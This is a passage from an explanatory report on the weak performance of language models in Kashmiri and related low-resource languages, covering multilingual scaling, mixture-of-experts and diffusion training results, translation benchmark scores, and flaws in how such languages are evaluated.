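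Small models built for a single task can get much worse as languages are added. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studies models that turn informal spellings into standard ones, a task that would be useful for Roman Kashmiri. Performance typically peaked at two or three languages and had fallen by about 40% at twelve. When the total amount of text was capped, the drop was about 52%. The paper presents the capped result as proof that the drop has nothing to do with the amount of data. That seems too strong, because under a cap each new language also leaves less text for the others, and the drop was steeper with the cap.

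In principle, a model can add languages without getting much worse at representing meaning. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity of a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers with which it represents words and sentences, need only grow with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 would then take no more additional capacity than going from 10 to 100. In practice, the paper still finds that models get worse as they add languages, and how much worse depends on the data, the computing power and the way researchers measure it. The proof also doesn't show that training on five million words of Kashmiri would produce such efficient embeddings.

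### Mixtures of experts

Many of the largest current models use a mixture-of-experts design, which relieves the crowding by adding many more parameters while keeping the computing for each token about the same. Some layers of the network contain several alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router sends each token to one or a few of them. The router learns how to divide up the work, so the developers don't have to assign experts to languages.

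*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* measures how much this helps. Its authors trained 64 small models, varying the size, the number of experts and the number of languages. They then compared models for 12 and for 200 languages on the same 12 languages, after the same number of tokens in each:

| Experts | Increase in loss from going to 200 languages |
|---|---|
| 1 (an ordinary model) | 0.080 |
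| 4 | 0.065 |
| 16 | 0.032 |
| 32 | 0.014 |

Using 32 experts removed 83% of the penalty. When the team repeated part of the experiment with different random starting points and different sets of 12 languages, the penalty still fell by between 66% and 93%.

Kashmiri is not among the 200 languages, but the results for groups of languages suggest what to expect for it. In the 200-language models, going from one expert to 32 lowered the loss by 0.196 in high-resource languages, 0.201 in medium-resource ones and 0.218 in low-resource ones. Adding experts therefore helped all three groups by nearly the same amount, and narrowed the gap between high- and low-resource languages by only 0.022.

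The same study gives more evidence that the curse affects small languages less. Expanding an ordinary model from 50 to 200 languages raised the loss by 0.046 in high-resource languages and by 0.022 in low-resource ones. In a model with 32 experts, the same expansion lowered the loss in low-resource languages by 0.018. All these effects are tiny compared with the roughly 3.9 that the 2022 formula adds to the loss for having only as much text as *KS-PRET-5M*. The models had at most 590 million active parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to large commercial models.

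Developers who add languages to a model also need to check individual languages as well as the average. In one of the study's forecasts, a model expanded from 50 to 200 languages needed 1.92 times as much computing to regain its old average on the original 50, and 32 of those 50 were still worse than before. A company could therefore truthfully report that its new model is as good as the old one on average even though its Kashmiri had declined.

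### Getting more from the same sentences

Most design changes help English as much as Kashmiri, but better ways of learning from repeated text could favour languages with little text. Developers have enough English text to train on most of it only once or a few times, while any substantial training on Kashmiri requires repeating the same text many times.

One candidate is the diffusion language model, which learns to fill gaps in text. The training program hides a random share of the tokens, and the model predicts them from the tokens that remain on both sides. To write, it starts with everything hidden and fills in the text over several steps. With *temy suuzu-kh tsi jom* ("He sent you to Jammu"), the model might have to supply *temy* on one training pass, with the past-tense verb in view, and the verb on the next. The same sentence provides a new exercise almost every time, whereas an ordinary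 model always predicts the next token from left to right.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 diffusion models with 100 ordinary autoregressive models, which predict each token from those before it. All the models used the same kind of Transformer and were trained on only 25, 50 or 100 million tokens of English, repeated up to 800 times. The autoregressive models were better at first but soon began to memorise their training data. On 100 million tokens, they did best after about 50 passes, and the diffusion models did best after 500.

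The team also re-estimated R*, the constant that Muennighoff and colleagues use to describe how long repeating data stays useful, and got about 500 for diffusion models instead of 15. Taken literally, the new value would raise the ceiling on the effective size of *KS-PRET-5M* from 194 million tokens to about 6 billion. However, later work suggests that most of the diffusion models' advantage came from how the team trained the ordinary models.

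Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with much stronger weight decay, the setting that discourages memorising. These are the losses for models with 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens of text:

| Weight decay | Ordinary model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Much stronger | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Diffusion won easily with the usual setting, but with the stronger one both kinds of model improved and the difference nearly disappeared. The ordinary model had a small lead, which may not be real because the diffusion figures are upper limits. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It attributes the benefit mainly to hiding tokens, and finds that ordinary models can match or beat diffusion when their training includes similar random disruption.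 *Masked Diffusion Language Models with Frequency-Informed Training* (2025) is more favourable to diffusion, but also finds that the results depend a lot on how the training program hides tokens.

Hiding tokens still helps a little when added to strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on each text both intact and with random tokens hidden, and had them predict the next token in both versions. This lowered the loss of their largest model from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. If this applied to *KS-PRET-5M*, its five million words would be about as useful as six and a half million without the method.

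A developer could use this method on only the Kashmiri part of the training, which would require very little extra computing. That would narrow the gap with English slightly. Switching a whole multilingual model to diffusion is less attractive, because diffusion models can need up to 16 times as much computing to match ordinary ones when training uses each text only once, as it does for most English text.

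Xu and colleagues also found that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones. The difference in loss between models trained on 100 million and 400 million tokens grew with model size. As models get bigger, they may therefore improve in both English and Kashmiri while the gap between the two widens. Adding text in other languages might reduce this effect, but the experiment didn't mix languages, so it couldn't test this.

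There seems to be no published test of diffusion training on a low-resource language. Prabhudesai and colleagues used only English, and Xu and colleagues used English and computer code. In applying their results to Kashmiri, the quality of the text is a bigger worry than the amount. The smallest English dataset, at 25 million tokens, is only about twice the size of *KS-PRET-5M*. But training on the same Kashmiri collection 500 times also repeats every misplaced vowel mark 500 times, and hiding random tokens does not correct the marks that remain.

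## How current models score in low-resource languages

Diffusion training for Kashmiri is still only an idea, but commercial models already translate the language, and the few published scores suggest that they read it far better than they write it. *LingBench++* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, on FLORES-200, a set of English sentences that people have translated into about 200 languages. The model translated ten sentences in each direction. The scores are in chrF, which resembles chrF++ but compares only characters, not whole words:

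| Language | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Kashmiri (Perso-Arabic) | 26.6 | 62.8 |
| Kashmiri (Devanagari) | 22.6 | 57.7 |
| Urdu | 56.8 | 69.4 |
| Hindi | 64.1 | 69.3 |
| Average of all languages | 43.9 | 64.3 |

The model scores near the average when translating from Kashmiri in its official script, but 17 points below the average when translating into it. Ten sentences are too few to rank the two scripts, and the team ran the test only once. But the 36-point difference between the two directions is too large to be chance. Developers have since released better models, so scores today are probably higher.

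### Which tests include Kashmiri

Three benchmarks include Kashmiri, but they all test translation, and none tests whether a model can write a letter or a story in the language. FLORES-200 covers Kashmiri in two scripts. *IndicTrans2* reports results on IN22, which covers all 22 of India's scheduled languages, including Kashmiri. The third benchmark comes from the KATHE 2026 competition, which had the University of Kashmir as its academic partner, according to Kashmir Life.

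Developers and researchers also tend to leave Kashmiri out of their tests. Google trained TranslateGemma partly on Kashmiri, but none of the 55 language pairs in the main test in the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* includes it. In *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, Jain, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) put 3,471 questions about India into 19 Indian languages. The only scheduled languages missing are Bodo, Santali and Kashmiri.

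Fewer than 30 languages have comprehensive benchmarks that don't rely on machine translation, according to *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026). After comparing 14 models on nine benchmarks, the paper proposes using translation scores as a substitute for such benchmarks. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the typical correlation between translation scores and scores on other tasks was around 0.9. A strong correlation across many languages doesn't mean that every language fits the pattern. For Kashmiri, the prediction would also depend on the direction of translation, since scores look average in one direction and very poor in the other.

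### Why reading is easier than writing

A model can translate *temy suuzu-kh tsi jom* into English if it recognises "he", "sent", "you" and "Jammu", because it can already arrange these words in English. It doesn't need to have learned that *temy* is the ergative form of "he". To translate "He sent you to Jammu" into Kashmiri, it has to choose *temy* over *su* and *tsi* over *tsye*, put the verb second, give it the right ending and add the vowel marks. The rest of a sentence can also help a reader guess what an unfamiliar word means, but it doesn't help a writer produce a word they don't know.

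Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because chrF scores for different target languages aren't on the same scale. Gemini scored 40.8 when translating into Mandarin and 44.1 into Bhojpuri, a language of northern India, but it surely doesn't write Bhojpuri better than Mandarin. Chinese words are only a character or two long, so a good synonym may not match the reference at all. The English sentences in FLORES-200 come from Wikimedia sites, which were almost certainly in Gemini's training data, so it may have memorized some of the English reference translations.

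An older study had mixed results. In *Assessing Translation capabilities of Large Language Models involving English and Indian Languages* (2023), Mujadia, Urlana and colleagues trained Meta's LLaMA models to translate between English and 22 Indian languages, including Kashmiri. On the conversational part of IN22, their best system averaged 44.0 chrF into Indian languages and 36.7 into English, but its BLEU score was higher into English (14.0) than into Indian languages (13.4). The original LLaMA models had learned from very little Indian text, so they may not have been able to read these languages as well as Gemini can.

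### How much of the low score is spelling

Vowel marks could account for much of Kashmiri's low score. They make up about one in eight characters in Malik and colleagues' sentences. chrF compares runs of one to six characters, and a missing mark breaks every run that should contain it. If every eighth character were a mark, and an otherwise perfect translation omitted them all, seven-eighths of the single characters would still match, but only a quarter of the six-character runs would. By this rough calculation, the translation would score about 60 out of 100.

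If missing marks reduce every score in the same proportion, a Kashmiri translation as good as Gemini's Urdu one would drop from 57 to about 34, not far above the 26.6 that Gemini got for Kashmiri. Misplaced marks would lower the score similarly. Kashmiri readers can cope with missing marks, so they would judge a translation that only left them out less harshly than its chrF score suggests.

This would be easy to check by deleting the marks from both the model's translations and the references and scoring them again. Scoring a good Urdu translation against the Kashmiri reference would also help. Urdu would get some points for shared letters and words, and nobody knows how far above that score 26.6 is. *Evaluating Extremely Low-Resource Machine Translation* (Kumar, Jyothi and Bhattacharyya, 2026) studies how BLEU and chrF++ respond to repetition, copied source text and variations in vowel signs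 in three small languages related to Hindi. It warns that BLEU often misrepresents quality when a language has little data.

Ratings by people should be more reliable, but the largest set for Kashmiri is puzzling. Ahsan, Mujadia and colleagues asked bilingual speakers to rate translations from 0 to 100 for *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025). The translations came from systems available in early 2024, including Google Translate, Microsoft's Bing and GPT-3.5. The team also included existing reference translations and deliberately damaged copies of them, such as copies with a fifth of the words changed at random. For most languages, they discarded the ratings of anyone who couldn't tell good translations from bad ones.

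They made an exception for Kashmiri, Sindhi and Dogri because they expected very little difference between good and bad translations in these languages, and the ratings confirmed this. Poor English among the raters is unlikely to explain the result, since the 13 Kashmiri raters averaged 8.8 out of 10 on an English reading test, the highest of the 11 groups that rated translations from English.

The machine translations were plausibly poor, but the good group also included the references. If Kashmiri readers see little difference between a reference and a copy with a fifth of its words changed, the reference may be poor too. Ahsan and colleagues say they don't know exactly how the public references were made, and assume that some are corrected machine translations. These aren't the FLORES-200 references, but anyone who relies on a Kashmiri score should first have a Kashmiri speaker read the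 translations used to calculate it.

### Konkani and a score that is too good

Konkani, spoken in and around Goa, is a useful comparison because it resembles Kashmiri in several ways. It is a scheduled language with little text, people write it in three scripts, and it has a much bigger relative, Marathi, that models can confuse it with. Fernandes and Patkar (2026), in *Konkani LLM*, tested 16 general models on 200 sentences. They also fine-tuned six of the smaller ones or their close relatives on Konkani lessons and conversations. These are some of the BLEU scores:

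| Model | As released | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 86.8 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.5 | |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.2 | |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.6 | 48.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.9 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5.6 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Command A | 1.9 | |

The models translated from Konkani into English, so their scores, which span a very wide range, measure how well they read Konkani and don't measure how well they write it.

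The top BLEU score, 87, is suspicious because it means that the model's English is nearly word for word the same as the reference. Two good translators seldom agree that closely, since one may write "He sent you to Jammu" and the other "It was he who sent you to Jammu". It's also odd that Gemini Flash, the smaller and cheaper model, beats Gemini 3 Pro by 15 BLEU points. Their scores differ by only 2.6 points on COMET, a program that imitates human ratings and depends less on exact wording. The most likely explanation is that someone used a Gemini Flash model to draft the English references.

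Fernandes and Patkar describe their test items as human-annotated but don't explain who or what translated them. Their transliteration test gives weak evidence that Gemini may have been involved. They wrote the sentences in Roman letters and then converted them to Devanagari and Kannada script. Gemini Flash did best at those two conversions, with BLEU scores of 78 and 67, compared with 30 to 48 for the other four conversions. Claude showed a milder version of the same pattern, though, so these two may simply be easier. Even without the Gemini models, the best scores are around 57, which is high for BLEU, so the leading models evidently read Konkani well.

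The fine-tuning results support the data explanation. Qwen 2.5 14B could hardly read Konkani before fine-tuning on about 92,000 examples, and afterwards it scored within seven points of GPT-5.2. Some of this gain may come from imitating Gemini models, which wrote the training examples and possibly the references. But Qwen's COMET score also rose from 57 to 84, so most of the improvement is probably real. The smallest model barely improved after training on the same examples, which suggests that a model needs a certain size to benefit from this kind of training.

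The only scores for writing are ratings by Gemini 3 Flash, on a scale from 1 to 5. The fine-tuned models averaged 4.0 for simple conversation and 2.6 for creative writing. Gemini 3 Flash may well overrate models trained on Gemini output, but that applies to both tasks, so the drop is probably real. Training on machine-generated Konkani could teach a model to converse about food and family without teaching it to write good stories.

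### What remains weak in Urdu

Models still make many mistakes in Urdu, which has far more text than Konkani or Kashmiri. For *Multilingual in Name Only?*, researchers asked GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 in November 2025 to write a 2,000-word story for each of 31 titles. Native speakers then marked the errors in the stories, which totaled about 152,000 words of Urdu.

Some of the grammar mistakes would be expected in Kashmiri too. When a character called Zarin quietly puts down a gun, Qwen leaves out *ne*, the word that marks the subject of a completed action. A similar mistake in Kashmiri would be writing *su* for *temy*. Other mistakes span several sentences. DeepSeek introduces a heroine and later gives her masculine verbs and a man's turban. Some sentences are grammatical but make no sense, including one with a chandelier inside a bus.

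Newer models may already avoid most of the simpler errors. The researchers gave 15 of the stories to GPT-5.5 and asked it to correct the language with as few changes as possible. Its corrections matched about 90% of the grammar, agreement, spelling and spacing errors that people had marked. It missed the changes in the heroine's gender, the cultural mistakes and the passages where characters slip into Punjabi. Since GPT-5.5 can correct most of the simpler errors, it would presumably make fewer of them in its own stories, but the researchers didn't test this.

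The researchers also tested whether the models lacked knowledge of Urdu or of particular Urdu texts. Ismat Chughtai's "Lihaf" ("The Quilt"), from 1942, is a famous story in which the quilt conceals a relationship between two women. Given that title, Qwen wrote about an actual quilt and repeated the word 35 times. None of the three models reproduced the plot of any of the five Urdu classics that the team checked, although all of them retold "The Tortoise and the Hare" faithfully. The researchers conclude that the classics were missing from the training data. This is plausible, and it would mean that fluency in a language doesn't make up for missing texts. However, a model trained on a story may still write a new one when the prompt asks for one.

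The models also wrote 21 stories in English for comparison. The researchers compared plot, tone and repetition but not grammar, so the study doesn't measure how much worse the models' Urdu is than their English.

### Working in English and answering in the wrong language

Some of the Urdu errors look like English in translation. Urdu has separate words for a father's mother (*dadi*) and a mother's mother (*nani*), and DeepSeek calls a maternal grandmother *dadi*. A rickshaw driver in a GPT-5.1 story mentions a "gas station", where a Pakistani would say "petrol pump". *Multilingual in Name Only?* attributes such errors to meanings that are anchored in English. (One of its examples is itself doubtful. It faults a man for calling his sister's son *bhanja*, which by its own definition means "sister's son".)

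Researchers who study the inner workings of models have proposed that a model first works out its answer in a dominant language, usually English, and then loses some of it when converting it to the language of the reply. They call this the translation barrier. It would explain why a model can work out the right answer to a Kashmiri question yet produce a garbled Kashmiri sentence. More Kashmiri text would still help, but mainly by improving that conversion.

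Researchers can't confirm from the Urdu stories that this happens, because a model that worked entirely in Urdu would also write "gas station" if it had learned from Urdu pages machine-translated from English. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to check whether the right answer appears in English in the network's intermediate layers before a wrong one comes out in Urdu.

Models sometimes reply in the wrong language. Characters in DeepSeek's Urdu stories switched to Punjabi partway through, although the request specified Urdu. All three models also inserted Roman and Devanagari script, and DeepSeek inserted Chinese and Cyrillic as well. Jain and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it isn't in the language of the question. This is fair to users, but a low score could mean either that a model didn't have the knowledge or that it answered correctly in Hindi.

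The FLORES-200 results suggest that models get the script wrong too. Minangkabau and Banjar are Indonesian languages that people write in both Roman and Arabic letters:

| Language and script | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Minangkabau (Roman) | 62.7 | 71.4 |
| Minangkabau (Arabic) | 8.1 | 61.4 |
| Banjar (Roman) | 52.0 | 60.6 |
| Banjar (Arabic) | 4.5 | 53.7 |

Gemini can read both languages in Arabic letters and write them in Roman ones, so it knows them. A chrF of 4.5 is so low that Gemini probably replied in Roman letters, which would leave hardly any characters matching the reference text. Similarly, it may have answered some of the ten Kashmiri requests in Urdu, which would have lowered its score without showing how good its Kashmiri is when it does use Kashmiri.

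### The gap to English over time

The gap between English and smaller languages has generally narrowed, partly because English had less room to improve. In its 2024 report on GPT-4o, OpenAI compared several models on multiple-choice questions translated into African languages. These are the percentages of correct answers for two of them:

| Model | English | Amharic | Hausa | Northern Sotho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
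| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3 | 6.1 | 26.1 | 26.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.9 | 42.7 | 58.5 | 37.4 |

The gap shrank from 74 points to 51 in Amharic and from 54 to 35 in Hausa, but grew slightly in Northern Sotho. GPT-3.5's Amharic score is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

Google's open models show a similar trend in translation from English. *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) compares Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, and its successor Gemma 3, with 12 billion. The score for German hardly changed, at 91.1 and 91.6, while Azerbaijani rose from 56.9 to 68.7. The larger size explains some of this. (The paper labels the scores as a kind of BLEU, but 91 is implausibly high for that, so they are probably from another measure.)

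Size alone makes a big difference to small languages. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* rates Gemma 3's translations from English with MetricX, a program that scores them from 0 (best) to 25 (worst):

| Target language | 4 billion parameters | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Urdu | 7.8 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Zulu | 21.5 | 14.8 | 9.1 |

The gap between German and Zulu falls from 19 points to 7. Xu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, but their models were trained without other languages. A large Gemma model can apply what it has learned from other languages to Zulu. Worse scores also have more room to improve.

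In big Indian languages, some models now answer factual questions about as well as they do in English. Jain and colleagues tested Gemma 4 and Sarvam 30B, a model that specialises in Indian languages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with Sarvam's averages for the Indian languages worked out from its scores by subject:

| Model | English | Hindi | Gujarati | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
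| Gemma 4 31B | 62.2 | 66.9 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Sarvam 30B | 48.7 | 38.6 | 40.7 | 35.0 |

The gap evidently depends on the model as well as the language, and a model built for Indian languages can have the larger gap. But the answers are only one to five words long, so the scores don't measure how well the models write.

Some other figures in the study need checking. Gemma 4's score for commercial studies in Odia is 69.1%, but no whole number of correct answers out of the subject's 153 questions gives that score (105 gives 68.6% and 106 gives 69.3%). Its Odia scores are also 0.1 or 0.2 points below its Telugu scores in all nine subjects, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The scores for the four languages in the table don't have these problems.

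Kashmiri has no comparable series of scores. The 2024 ratings and the 2025 test of Gemini used different sentences and different scales, so they can't show how fast models are improving.

### Tests that machines translated

Tests in a new language are usually translated from English. *Benchmarking Hindi LLMs* (2025) argues that such tests often measure how well a model understands translated English rather than how fluent it is in the language. Translation can also change how hard a question is. For example, "The book didn't fit in the bag because it was too big. What was too big?" is easier in Urdu, where the word for "book" is feminine and a common word for "bag" is masculine, so the form of "big" gives the answer away. *KyrgyzLLM-Bench* (2026), which tested 26 models on questions prepared in Kyrgyz, examines how translation changes the apparent plausibility of the possible answers.

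A Kashmiri dataset from 2025 shows that a high score can be misleading. In *Dataset creation and benchmarking for Kashmiri news snippet classification*, Deyar, Ramani and colleagues (2025) translated 15,036 English news snippets into Kashmiri with Microsoft's Bing, then edited them by hand to make sure each fitted its category, such as sports, politics or medicine. Models had to name each snippet's category. The best of the Transformer models they tried reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 would mean that it found every snippet in every category with no false matches.

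That model was ParsBERT, which was built for Persian. It learned from labelled Kashmiri snippets before the test, but it can recognise a sports story from a few names and borrowed words like "cricket", with hardly any Kashmiri grammar. Machine translation makes this even easier because it tends to translate the same English term the same way every time, while human journalists vary their words and spelling. Bing was also one of the systems in Ahsan and colleagues' study, where Kashmiri raters saw little difference between good and damaged translations, so the snippets may contain a good deal of bad Kashmiri that the editing didn't remove. The dataset could be useful for sorting news, but a score of 0.98 on it is not evidence of general competence in Kashmiri.

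Tests also favour the models that helped make them. A Gemini model wrote and checked the questions in Jain and colleagues' test, then came first in English with 86.9%, almost 25 points ahead of Gemma 4. The team acknowledges the overlap. If the Konkani references also came from a Gemini model, two of the most relevant tests for Indian languages have the same flaw.

### From scores to causes

Languages with more text tend to score higher, but this doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the text. *LingBench++* compared Gemini's scores with the six resource classes from the 2020 study by Joshi and colleagues. The correlation was 0.60 for translation from English and 0.47 for translation into English. It makes sense that writing a language depends more on resources than reading it, but both correlations leave much of the variation unexplained. Language family predicted scores about as well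 as resource class did. The two overlap, since most languages with plenty of text are Indo-European, but the analysis tested each one separately.

The classes are also too broad to explain Kashmiri's position. Kashmiri is in class 1, but so are Welsh and Uyghur, which scored 76.8 and 57.1 for translation from English. Uyghur uses an Arabic script, so the script alone can't explain Kashmiri's low score. But Uyghur writes its vowels as full letters, so a model can't lose points for leaving out vowel marks. Uyghur may also have more text online than Kashmiri, and the scores don't show which of these differences explains the gap.

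Script did not significantly predict scores across all the languages in the study. That doesn't rule out an effect, because the study has only a few languages for most scripts other than Roman. Models score much lower in Minangkabau and Banjar when the text is in Arabic letters rather than Roman ones, but those languages probably have much less text in Arabic letters.

The effect of the tokenizer is just as hard to separate from the effect of the amount of text. Mujadia and colleagues counted the characters that had their own entries in the vocabularies of several models. LLaMA's vocabulary had 45 of the 256 characters in the Perso-Arabic range and 38 of the 128 in Devanagari, but none of the 91 in the Odia script. The model had to build the rest from bytes. Since a vocabulary reflects the text it was built from, a model with little Odia text will usually have a poor tokenizer for Odia too.

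Developers also create less new training text for languages that models already write badly. For TranslateGemma, Google had Gemini write up to 10,000 training translations per language pair for the languages in the main test and 30 others, including Corsican, Hawaiian and Western Frisian, which each have fewer than a million speakers. Kashmiri got only human translations from two existing collections, one of which is a list of words. Google chose human translations for the lower-resource languages, presumably because Gemini didn't write those languages well enough to produce training text.
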